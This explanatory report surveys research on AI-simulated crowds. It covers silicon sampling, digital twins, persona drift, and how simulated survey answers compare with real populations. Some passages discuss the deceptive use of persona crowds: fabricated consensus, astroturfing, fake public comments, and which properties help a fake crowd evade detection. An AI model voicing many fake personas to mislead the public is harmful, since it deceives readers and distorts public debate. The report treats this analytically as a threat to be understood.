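# Measuring How Well AI Systems Can Simulate Crowds of Distinct People

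## Simulated crowds and the properties that can be measured

A simulated crowd consists of many personas, voiced by one or a few AI language models, that somebody presents or studies as separate people. A persona is a description of a person (age, job, views, history) that a model receives with an instruction to speak as that person. Researchers and companies use simulated crowds to estimate how a real population would answer a survey. The same technique can fill a comment thread or a public consultation with fake supporters. Both uses depend on how well a model can keep many personas distinct, but in different ways, so a crowd that is useless for one may work well for the other.

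### Where the idea came from

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) coined the term silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*, published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They used OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained on internet text, and people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters. If $B$ is a person's background and $V$ is their vote, the model's overall vote shares come from $P(V \mid B)\,P(B_{\text{model}})$, where the second factor reflects the mix of backgrounds in its training text. Argyle and colleagues instead took the backgrounds from real respondents to the American National Election Studies, which replaces the second factor with $P(B_{\text{survey}})$. The first factor stays the same, so the method works only if the model already predicts accurately how people of a given background vote. GPT-3 did this rather well in their tests on US politics. The term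 is now used more loosely for asking a model to answer a survey as many personas in order to estimate what a real population would say. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a digital twin as a persona built from one real person's earlier answers, interviews and other data to predict that person.

The deceptive use has precedents. One is astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support by hiding who is behind the messages. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) studies an online political form, in which a political actor gives people incentives to spread information while posing as ordinary citizens. Form letters are a more innocent precedent, since the real people who sign them may well agree with them. The Administrative Conference of the United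 States' *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) uses the term "mass comment campaign" for an organisation's effort to get large numbers of identical or nearly identical comments sent to a federal agency. It treats computer-generated and fraudulent comments as separate problems. Fraud is a large problem if ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake* is right about that 2017 proceeding.

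Social media companies needed a rule that did not depend on the content of messages. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) used the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for groups of accounts "working together to mislead people about who they are". The current policy of its parent company Meta, *Inauthentic Behavior*, reserves the term for particularly sophisticated operations that centre on false identities and whose operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. The definition does not specify who or what writes the posts. A firm could break the rule by giving accounts to a thousand simulated personas, but not by questioning them in private to test a questionnaire.

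### How a model comes to speak as a person

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), written $p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Argyle and colleagues give an example of how the context changes the probabilities. The word "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". A persona description placed at the start of the context likewise makes some replies more likely and others less, without changing the model itself.

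Argyle and colleagues wrote first-person backstories for GPT-3, which mainly continued text. Each gave the speaker's ideology, party, race, sex, income and age in a few sentences, then began an answer for the model to finish, such as a list of four words describing Democrats. One backstory of a young, upper-class, strongly Republican white man led to "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". Later models follow instructions, so a researcher can address them directly. In a dietary example from Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, the prompt casts the model as a survey participant, gives it a demographic profile and requests a list of everything it ate and drank in the past day. The model produces an invented list of sweet tea, grilled chicken, an apple and brown rice, with weights in grams. On a simulated social network, the model responds to a thread or a feed of posts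 instead of a question.

Because software draws the tokens at random, the same persona can give different replies to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how much the replies vary. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks unlikely tokens more often. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), most survey simulations use 0.7. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) used 1.0 to write varied personas and 0.3 to keep their answers to questions stable.

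This randomness is too small to stand in for the differences between people with the same profile, at least in the data Suchecki and Florès (2026) report in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from one real participant in the European Social Survey, and put 15 attitude questions to them using Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The variation between runs of the same persona was only 12% of the human variation that the profile leaves unexplained.

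A persona that appears more than once also needs a memory, because a model has no record of earlier calls unless the software supplies one. Joon Sung Park and colleagues designed an influential memory system for *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulated town of 25 characters. As described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the system keeps a timestamped log of everything the character has perceived, done and thought. Before each action, the software retrieves the entries that are most recent, important and relevant. From time to time, the model condenses the log into broader conclusions. The persona description goes into every prompt. Simpler arrangements also work. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), Roytburg and Ippolito built a simulated social network where each agent's turn began with a recap of its recent activity and the replies it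 had received, a one-line reminder of its persona, and a feed of other agents' posts.

### One model behind every voice

All of these devices change the context, but the same model reads it for every member of the crowd and brings the same habits of phrasing and judgement. To measure how strongly these habits persist, Roytburg and Ippolito collected 145,090 posts and comments that five open-weight models wrote under 43 personas, and trained a simple classifier on the frequencies of words and letter sequences. It identified the model behind an unseen text 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time, compared with 2.3% for guessing the persona at random. The personas therefore clearly affect the writing, but the model affects it much more. When the writing of each model-persona pair was averaged, its closest match was the same model under a different persona in 92% of cases. One model often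 mentioned audit trails, and another often described things as resonating deeply. The models were fairly small (20 to 32 billion parameters) and the personas came from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, so the exact percentages may not apply to large models simulating humans.

Using several models to simulate a crowd should help, though perhaps less than one would expect. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 replies to open-ended requests. If each model had written in its own way, the 50 most similar replies to a request would all have come from one model. On average they came from about eight. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that comparing these replies with replies to unrelated requests was too easy a test, because any two answers to the same question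 resemble each other somewhat. A stricter comparison removed much of the effect but not all of it, and changing the prompt reliably made the replies more diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. Their objection also applies to simulated crowds, which should be compared with real people answering the same question, because real people repeat each other too.

### Four properties

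Whether a simulated crowd is "realistic" is too vague a question to test. Researchers can test four narrower properties.

**Consistency within a voice** is the degree to which a persona gives compatible answers when asked again and keeps its views and manner through a long exchange. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports that, across seven models, personas' descriptions of themselves stayed much the same throughout conversations, but the traits observers could see in their behaviour faded.

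**Match to a real population** is how closely the crowd's answers reproduce the averages, the spread and the links between answers and background found in the people it stands for. A crowd can match groups well but individuals poorly. In Gligorić's data, women in their late sixties with similar weights and no special diet had daily intakes ranging from roughly 500 to 2,500 kilocalories, and the models could not tell these women apart. Suchecki and Florès found the same pattern in attitudes. The synthetic answers correlated with the typical answer for a profile at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini), while the answers of real people with those profiles correlated with it at 0.44. The synthetic answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the particular person behind each persona.

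**Difference between voices** is how closely the differences among members of the crowd match those among real people, in both amount and kind. The usual failure is under-dispersion, in which simulated answers vary less than those of the people being simulated.

**Resistance to detection** has to be measured for both single voices and whole crowds. A single voice resists detection if readers and software cannot tell one message or account from a human one. In a study by Argyle and colleagues, hired judges attributed 61.7% of human word lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to humans. A crowd resists detection if comparing its messages does not reveal a common source. Human astroturfers also have trouble hiding a common source. In the campaigns that Schoch and colleagues examined, an average of 74% of the accounts engaged in simple coordinated tweeting or retweeting.

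A simulated crowd can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose a town asks 100 residents to rate a plan to close a street to cars, from 1 to 5. Twenty residents choose each score, so the average is 3. A model then answers as 100 personas matched to the residents, and every persona answers 3, today and again next week. The average is right and each persona is consistent, but the personas don't differ from one another, and the simulation leaves out the 20 residents who strongly oppose the plan. If each persona instead picks a score at random, the average and the spread both look right, but the personas are no longer consistent. The same persona might answer 1 today and 5 next week, and no answer depends on which persona gives it.

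Real models come close to both extremes. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas and a 44-item personality questionnaire, then compared the results with those of 2,058 Americans. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model tuned on literary characters, gave the middle answer 83.7% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model made for role-play, produced a varied and evenly spread crowd that lay almost entirely outside the human range, and only 6% of the real participants had a simulated persona near them. When this model introduced the same persona three times, the texts differed almost as much as texts from different personas.

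Models that followed their assigned personas closely still exaggerated the differences between personas. Xiao and colleagues measured how closely each persona's answers matched its assigned trait levels. Every model with a rank correlation above 0.9 on this test separated its "high" and "low" personas by more than six standard deviations on average, whereas personality researchers already call a gap of two huge. Adding more personas barely helped. The study's personas were invented combinations of attributes from many countries, which makes them harder to compare with an American sample, although Qwen3-32B also produced separate clusters when given the participants' own profiles. Xiao and colleagues tested none of the general-purpose frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

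### Accuracy and plausibility

Researchers simulate crowds to learn about real people. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, apply a standard from the older simulation literature called "operational validity", which requires output accurate enough for the model's intended purpose. They reviewed 35 simulation papers and found that much of the field uses a weaker standard. In 22 of the papers, the only primary check was somebody's judgement, often of whether the agents seemed believable. Believability was a fair goal for *Generative Agents*, which set out to create lifelike characters for interactive settings, and *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) accepts it for demonstrations and brainstorming. But it is a poor guide to what a population thinks, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) relays a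 warning from psychology and cognitive science against confusing linguistic plausibility with validity.

Small errors in simulated answers can still bias a study's findings. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a study that relates donations to political affiliation. If supporters of two equally large parties both donate 50 dollars on average, but the simulated donors give 55 in one party and 45 in the other, the overall average is correct but the study reports a 10-dollar gap between the parties that does not exist. The error in the estimated gap is $\mathrm{Cov}(Z, \varepsilon)/\mathrm{Var}(Z)$, where $Z$ marks the party and $\varepsilon$ is the simulation's error, so errors that average to zero still bias the estimate whenever they correlate with the variable under study. They also cite a test in which machine-made labels were 90% accurate but biased an estimate by about 30%, and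 the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

A model that misjudges public opinion can still be useful for deception. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the threat as groups of coordinated AI agents that infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. The operator wants to misrepresent the real population, since there would be little reason to fake a view that the public already held in the desired numbers. Readers of a comment thread see only a handful of messages and have no survey to compare them with. A model's errors in estimating public opinion are therefore weak evidence about whether it could pass for a member of the public, and its success in fooling readers doesn't show that it can replace a poll.

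The two uses share some weaknesses. Under-dispersion damages a researcher's estimate whether or not anyone notices it. It damages a deceiver only when someone compares many of the messages, which a platform or a government agency can do but a passing reader usually cannot. Consistency matters more to a deceiver the longer each identity has to last. A single comment to an agency requires no memory, while an account that argues with the same people for months does.

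## Whether one simulated person stays consistent and resembles a real one

A persona can be judged separately on coherence, which is whether its answers fit each other, and individual accuracy, which is whether they match those of the real person it stands for. Suppose a model answers survey questions as Ruth, a retired nurse who has taken the same survey. If it answers that she wants more public spending on hospitals and would pay higher taxes for it, its answers are coherent, but they are inaccurate if Ruth opposes both. Coherence is easier to measure because researchers can test it on invented personas, whereas accuracy requires a real person's answers.

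### Scoring coherence

The simplest test is to ask a persona each question twice and count how often the two answers match. Questionnaires also contain reversed items, such as "I talk a lot" and "I am usually quiet", where someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scorer replaces an answer $x$ to the reversed item with $6 - x$ before comparing the two. A respondent who answers 5 to both statements therefore gets scores of 5 and 1, which contradict each other.

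For a whole questionnaire, the usual score is Cronbach's alpha, whose definition in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) can be written as

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{V_{\text{total}} - (V_1 + V_2 + \dots + V_k)}{V_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of questions, $V_1$ to $V_k$ are the variances of the answers to each question across respondents, and $V_{\text{total}}$ is the variance of their total scores. If the answers to different questions are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the question variances and alpha is 0. If the answers rise and fall together across respondents, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum and alpha approaches 1. For ten questions with equal variances, an average correlation of 0.3 between questions gives an alpha of 0.81, and 0.5 gives 0.91.

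Cronbach's alpha describes a set of respondents rather than one person, and it can stay high when their answers are unrealistic. For example, halving every variance in the formula leaves it unchanged. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), simulated answers to two questionnaires, one on PCs and one on mobile devices, had variances 41% to 51% as large as the human ones, yet alpha stayed near 0.94, within 0.02 of the human values. Even when the persona description included relevant information, the simulated respondents chose the lowest answer only about 1.3% of the time, less than a tenth of the human rate.

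Other measures test whether a simulated person stays consistent during a conversation. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks each line against the persona description, checks lines against one another for contradictions, and asks about the persona's beliefs at several points. One failure it describes is a simulated patient with depression who turns cheerful after a single exchange. *SPASM* (2026) measures how far a persona drifts over time. Before each turn, it asks the model a fixed set of questions about the persona in a separate call, so that the questions don't affect the conversation. It converts the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and treats a growing distance from the first answers as drift.

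That method relies on a persona's self-reports, so it would not have detected the change in the *Stable Personas* experiments, where only the traits visible in behaviour faded.

### Drift in long conversations

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements. The researchers had seven models play eight fictional characters, including Michael Scott and HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. Some conversations were interviews about the character, and in others the user wanted practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut, so they could compare a model's early and late answers without running thousands of long conversations.

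The characters' knowledge, style and ability to stay in role all declined, more so in the practical conversations. Scores on a personality test moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no persona. The decline was not caused by length limits, since even the longest conversations fitted well within the amount of text the models could process. An AI judge did most of the scoring, and its agreement with a human rater was substantial but imperfect (a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Famous characters may also drift differently from the ordinary people in survey simulations.

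An often-cited earlier study by Li and colleagues (2024) had a more dramatic result. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), it found significant drift within eight rounds, but the model was LLaMA-2-70B, which is now very old. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews the suspected causes. One is that the persona description makes up a smaller share of the text as the text grows, so the model gives it less weight. Another is that training rewards agreeable, expected replies, which would pull any persona towards the standard assistant. The results of Luz de Araujo and colleagues fit both explanations.

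Drift is not inevitable, however. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters in simulated story worlds and scored how well they maintained the characters' knowledge, relationships and traits. When a model had an explicit persona, average scores stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median trend over a run was zero. Without one, the model inferred the character from earlier scenes and matched the intended persona less and less as the story went on. The result with a persona may be better here because a story keeps reminding the model of its role, while a request for a shortbread recipe prompts it to behave as an assistant.

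Training can also help. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* rewarded a model for staying consistent over whole conversations, which reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated real speakers in civic meetings and measured how accurately simulated turns could be matched to the right speaker. Between early and late turns, that accuracy shifted by an average of 0.128 with prompting alone and 0.080 after fine-tuning (further training on examples). Fine-tuning reduced the shift in 12 of 18 comparisons.

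### Accuracy against a real person

None of these scores shows whether a persona resembles a particular person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* by building a persona for each of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours, using a script by sociologists that covered topics from childhood to money and policing. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour. They also completed a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for money and took part in five experiments. For each question, the software gave GPT-4o the participant's full interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to answer as that person.

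Two weeks later, the participants answered everything except the interview again. This second round matters because people don't always repeat their own answers, and a simulation can hardly be blamed for missing an answer that its subject would not give twice. On the General Social Survey, the personas matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, and the participants matched 81.25% of their own. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get a normalised accuracy:

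$$\frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85$$

Dividing by the retest figure doesn't remove the credit for easy guesses. Personas built only from age, gender, race and political ideology already scored 0.71, so the interviews account for the rise from 0.71 to 0.85. Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1.0. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question nine times out of ten, at random. Two of their answers agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, but a simulation that always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is $0.9 / 0.82$, or about 1.10.

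In a late-2026 revision, Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that nearly repeated the interview, such as whether the participant was born in the United States, and repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5. On the remaining 150 questions, the interview personas were right 69.4% of the time, compared with 65.6% for GPT-4o and 79.5% for the participants' own retest. Adding each person's other survey answers raised Opus to 72.8%, a normalised accuracy of 0.92. A conventional statistical model got 72.6% with no language model at all, using a person's survey answers and demographics, but it first had to learn from about 840 other people's answers to each question. The language model's advantage was that it needed no such examples. (Park and two co-authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. The study's design and data collection predate it.)

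*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less encouraging result. Its digital twins used *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job, and put the same questions to their twins. The correlation between the people's answers and the twins' answers averaged about 0.20 across the outcomes, so the twins' answers accounted for only around 4% of the variation between people. The twins also varied less than the people on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

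Peng and colleagues also measured how close each twin came to its person, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The full twins scored 0.748, personas with only demographic details 0.746, and a model with no personal information 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, so a score near 0.75 means little by itself. The extra data improved the correlation, which was 0.145 with demographics alone, and the paper gives an example of how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two similar people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas answer 3 for both, while full twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off in both cases, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced similar results, and the best version reached a correlation of 0.23.

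Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested a method that requires no new interviews. They gave three open-weight models a respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions from a 2024 Taiwanese election survey, then had them predict that person's answers to 14 others. The models saw no examples of other people's complete answers (a "zero-shot" test), although the prompt did include the overall distribution of responses. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was exactly right 52.1% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time, and a random forest (a conventional statistical method) trained on about 960 other respondents was right 58.3% of the time.

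Ku and colleagues stress that the language model reached roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy. Always guessing the most common answer would reach 80%, so a fairer description is that the model achieved a little under half of the random forest's improvement over that baseline. Accuracy also varied widely by topic. Averaged over the three models, it was 67% on which party would best improve welfare and 23% on where the respondent stood between independence and unification with China. Nobody can calculate a normalised accuracy for the survey because it has no retest.

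### Why the results differ

| Study | Information about each person | What the model predicted | Result | Demographics alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, 2026 revision | Two-hour interview | 150 questions from an established survey | 69.4% exact matches | 60.4% |
| Peng and colleagues | Answers to over 500 questions | 164 outcomes in 19 new studies | Correlation of 0.20 | 0.145 |
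| Ku and colleagues | 28 answers and demographics | 14 other questions in the same survey | 52.1% exact matches | 47.0% (statistical model) |

Some of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. Park and colleagues mostly report correlations within each person, across several questions or games. Peng and colleagues calculate them across people, one outcome at a time, which is a harder test. The interview personas built with Opus had a correlation of 0.48 with their participants across the five economic games, but only 0.11 across people within a single game. A simulation can do well on the first measure just by reproducing the general tendency to give more in some games than in others, but doing well on the second requires predicting which people give more than others.

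The measure does not fully explain the gap, though. On personality traits, the same interview personas had a correlation of 0.56 across people, compared with 0.20 in the twin studies. The remaining gap probably has more to do with the information about each person and how new the questions were.

An interview's relevance to the question mattered more than its length. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. By Opus's own assessment, the transcripts stated the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and stated or implied 41%, but they gave a basis for inferring choices in the economic games in only 5.5% of cases. The interviews did not improve the simulation of those games, where the simulated choices were no closer to the real ones than a guess of the average for everybody. Peng and colleagues also built their twins from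 a great deal of information, but much of it may have had little to do with hiring algorithms or luxury goods.

New questions also remove help that a model may get from its training data. The General Social Survey is decades old, and researchers have written about it at length. Peng and colleagues saw a clear sign of this help when they tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not at all in a newly designed one. The Taiwanese test falls in between, because the models never saw the answers they had to predict, but each target question had at least one related question among the 28, such as trust in a different institution.

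Relevant information helps only if the model can connect it to the question. On independence and unification, the random forest was right 56% of the time, compared with 23% for the language models given the same answers. The respondents' other answers evidently contained clues, and the random forest had learned from other Taiwanese voters how to use them. Ku and colleagues attribute the language models' low accuracy mainly to the difficulty of an 11-point scale that captures several attitudes at once, and suggest that caution about a sensitive subject may also have contributed.

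### Excessive consistency

People don't always repeat their own answers, and a realistic persona should reproduce this inconsistency, but current personas do not. Park and colleagues ran the interview personas of 200 participants twice with Opus. The two runs agreed on 96% of the General Social Survey questions, while the participants repeated their own earlier answers on 80%. On individual items of the personality questionnaire, agreement was 92% for the personas and 58% for the participants. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent answers to related items are, was 0.84 on that questionnaire for the participants and between 0.90 and 0.92 for personas built from interviews, surveys or both.

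Simulated people were also too consistent in other studies. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them complete a 68-question survey about work. A simulated respondent's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for a real respondent's. A simple classifier could tell every model's answers from the human ones almost perfectly. Real people are even less consistent in conversation. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), real human conversations averaged 5.2 out of 10 when an AI judge scored them for consistency. People repeated themselves, wandered off topic and left questions half answered. A simulated conversation that scored 10 on such a scale would therefore be less realistic than one that scored 5.

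Park and colleagues attribute the higher alpha to less noise in the answers, so they do not count it as a distortion. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict what a person usually thinks, since copying their slips would make the prediction worse. The argument is weaker when simulated answers are meant to stand in for survey data, because noise affects how strongly answers appear to be related and how many respondents a study needs. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the participants, whose views could have changed over the two weeks.

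People's inconsistency has a pattern, which is harder to reproduce in a persona than inconsistency alone. In the data from Park and colleagues, the questions on which participants changed their answers most tended to be those that were least reliable in earlier rounds of the General Social Survey. People with the least education and the lowest incomes changed their answers more than others did, as did political moderates. A higher temperature setting makes a persona's answers more varied and could lower the agreement between two runs from 96% to 80%, but this random variation would not concentrate the changes in the same questions and groups.

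## How closely simulated samples match a population's opinions

A simulated sample can be wrong about many individuals and still be right about the population if its errors cancel out. If a model wrongly predicts that Ruth supports higher taxes and that her neighbour opposes them, the share in favour stays the same. Pollsters and market researchers usually want that share, so they judge a simulated sample by how closely its percentages match those of a real survey.

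### From profiles to percentages

Verasight has published a series of tests of silicon sampling. The company sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its reports describe the methods in detail and include the cases where simulation worked. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) is the most elaborate test and shows the usual steps.

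The researchers first drew profiles of 1,000 adult citizens from the American Community Survey, a large government survey that records age, sex, race, education, income and location. The survey doesn't cover politics, so they trained statistical models on about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews and used them to fill in each person's likely party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. They then gave each profile to GPT-5.4 with 16 survey questions.

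Many studies collect a single answer from each persona. Morris and colleagues asked for a probability for every answer option, such as a 65% chance that this person approves of the president, 30% that they disapprove and 5% that they don't know. The last step before the comparison is weighting. If graduates make up half of the profiles but only 35% of adults, each graduate should count as 0.7 of a person. With $w_i$ as the weight of persona $i$ and $p_{ik}$ as its probability of giving answer $k$, the estimated share of the population giving that answer is

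$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_{ik}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A procedure called raking adjusts the weights for one trait after another until the sample matches the population on all of them.

Finally, the researchers compared the estimates with real survey results. This comparison somewhat favored the simulation, because the same pool of interviews supplied the profiles' politics, the political weights and the real percentages. GPT-5.4 was not given the answers it had to predict, but the sample's political make-up was bound to be about right.

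### Measuring the distance

Suppose that in a real survey 55% approve of a policy, 40% disapprove and 5% don't know, while the simulated figures are 68%, 32% and 0%. The gaps are 13, 8 and 5 points. The mean absolute error is their average, about 8.7 points. The total variation distance is half their sum:

$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |\hat{p}_k - p_k| = \tfrac{1}{2}(13 + 8 + 5) = 13 \text{ points}$$

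This means that 13% of the simulated respondents would have to change their answers for the two sets of percentages to agree.

The mean absolute error tends to be smaller when a question has more options, because it averages the same disagreement over more of them. A distance of 13 points gives an error of 13 with two options, 8.7 with three and 5.2 with five. Errors from surveys whose questions have different numbers of options are therefore only roughly comparable.

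Real polls also have random error. If 50% of a population holds an opinion, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people will misestimate that share by about 1.3 points on average. Interviewing more people reduces this error, but adding personas doesn't correct a model that is wrong about the population. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 personas to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

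### Results from 2022 to 2024

Early results on voting were close to those of real respondents. When Argyle and colleagues simulated the 2012 US election, GPT-3 gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote, compared with 40.4% among the respondents, according to figures that Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quote in *Tastes without distinction*.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) examined the opinions that models express without a persona and how far describing a demographic group can shift them. It turned Pew Research Center surveys into multiple-choice questions and compared each model's distribution of answers with the public's (the online review *AI-generated survey data* summarises the results). Every demographic group's answers were closer to the overall population's than any model's were. Training on human feedback made the models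 less representative, and one such model put over 99% of its probability on a single answer to most questions. Such a model cannot represent a divided public by default, so any spread in its answers has to come from the personas.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, showed that accurate averages can hide other errors. They had ChatGPT adopt the personas of American National Election Studies respondents and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from cold to warm. The average ratings were close to the real ones. The researchers then ran the kind of regression that political scientists use to study such data. Each coefficient measures how much warmer or colder the ratings given by people with a particular trait are, when other traits are equal. According to *AI-generated survey data*, 48% of the coefficients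 differed significantly from the real ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. A researcher using the simulated data would therefore have got the direction of about 15% of the relationships wrong. The same prompt also gave substantially different results in April and July 2023, because OpenAI had updated the model without saying so.

### Tests with newer models

Verasight's tests have used steadily newer models, but their accuracy has depended more on the subject than on the date.

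| Test | Model | Subject | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, August 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | Common political questions | 4 points |
| Verasight, October 2025 | GPT-5 | Coffee habits and brands | 19.8 points |
| Verasight, January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 52 questions on many subjects | 14.5 points |
| Verasight, June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 16 questions, mostly political | 6.6 points |

The 4-point error in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) came from the best of several OpenAI models; the worst was off by 23 points. For the coffee survey, *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior* (Morris and Leff, 2025) simulated 1,519 Americans. Among real respondents, 56% drank coffee at least once a day and 17% never drank it, compared with 91% and 0% of the personas. The 52 questions in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) covered topics from democracy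 to meal-delivery apps. The error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care.

Morris and Leff excluded multiple-answer questions from these figures because the personas did so badly on them. The personas never chose 24 of the 77 options on those questions, including one that 40% of real respondents selected.

Academic tests have found errors of a similar size. In a draft paper, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026), Shor, Kennedy and Austin compared about 30 models with the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which asked more than 17,000 Americans about 30 policies. The models' average error in estimating the share of people who supported a policy ranged from 8 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 24 for a small open-weight model. Larger models generally did better, but not always. The newer Gemini 3 Flash had an average error of 9 points, and GPT-5 mini had an average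 error of 14. None of the models tested was among the most capable of its time.

Ma and colleagues used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate 9,249 respondents to a 2012 US survey on the arts, generating 60 sets of answers for each person. Real respondents said they liked 24% of the 17 music genres listed, while the personas liked between 40% and 46%. Only 26% of real respondents liked gospel, compared with 76% to 89% of the personas. The average error across genres is 18 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model.

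The personas also exaggerated some differences between groups and nearly erased others. Women in the real survey were about 11 percentage points more likely than comparable men to like Broadway musicals, and the simulations widened that gap by another 45 points. Real women were also more likely than men to like country music, but this difference nearly disappeared among the personas.

Giving a model a persona does not always make its answers more accurate. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' answers to 31 World Values Survey questions with and without descriptions of real American respondents. Adding eight traits, such as age, religion and income, changed the share of answers that matched the respondent's own from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama-2-13B, and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B.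 Neither change was statistically significant. Random guessing would have matched 27.3% of answers.

Both models are small, and Llama-2 is old, so more capable models may make better use of the descriptions. The test also scored individual matches, which are weak evidence of how well a simulation reproduces a population's percentages. Still, the result is a reason to also run every simulation without personas, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the personas helped.

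### Familiar subjects and published results

The June 2026 test came within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in the congressional elections and 2.1 points on approval of President Trump, about as close as a real poll of 1,000 people would get. It missed by 11.0 points on a choice between tax cuts and social spending, and by 12.8 on how much people had heard about the US military strike in Venezuela.

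One possible explanation is leakage, meaning that the training data already contained the survey's results. A model could then reproduce the right percentages without having learned how people of different backgrounds think. Pollsters have published thousands of results on presidential approval, so accuracy on that question is weak evidence that a model could replace a new poll. Shor and colleagues chose a 2021 survey because they could be reasonably sure that every model's training data extended to that year. This makes the models easier to compare, but any of them could have been trained on the published results. Shor and colleagues discuss leakage but do not test for it.

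Leakage cannot explain everything, however. The models did badly on the arts survey, even though it dates from 2012 and has been widely used in research. In the January 2026 test, the error was only 3.8 points on whether people would like to visit "Trump Land", a theme park that does not exist. The models are unlikely to have had access to survey results about it, but interest in the park closely follows party, and the personas included each person's 2024 vote.

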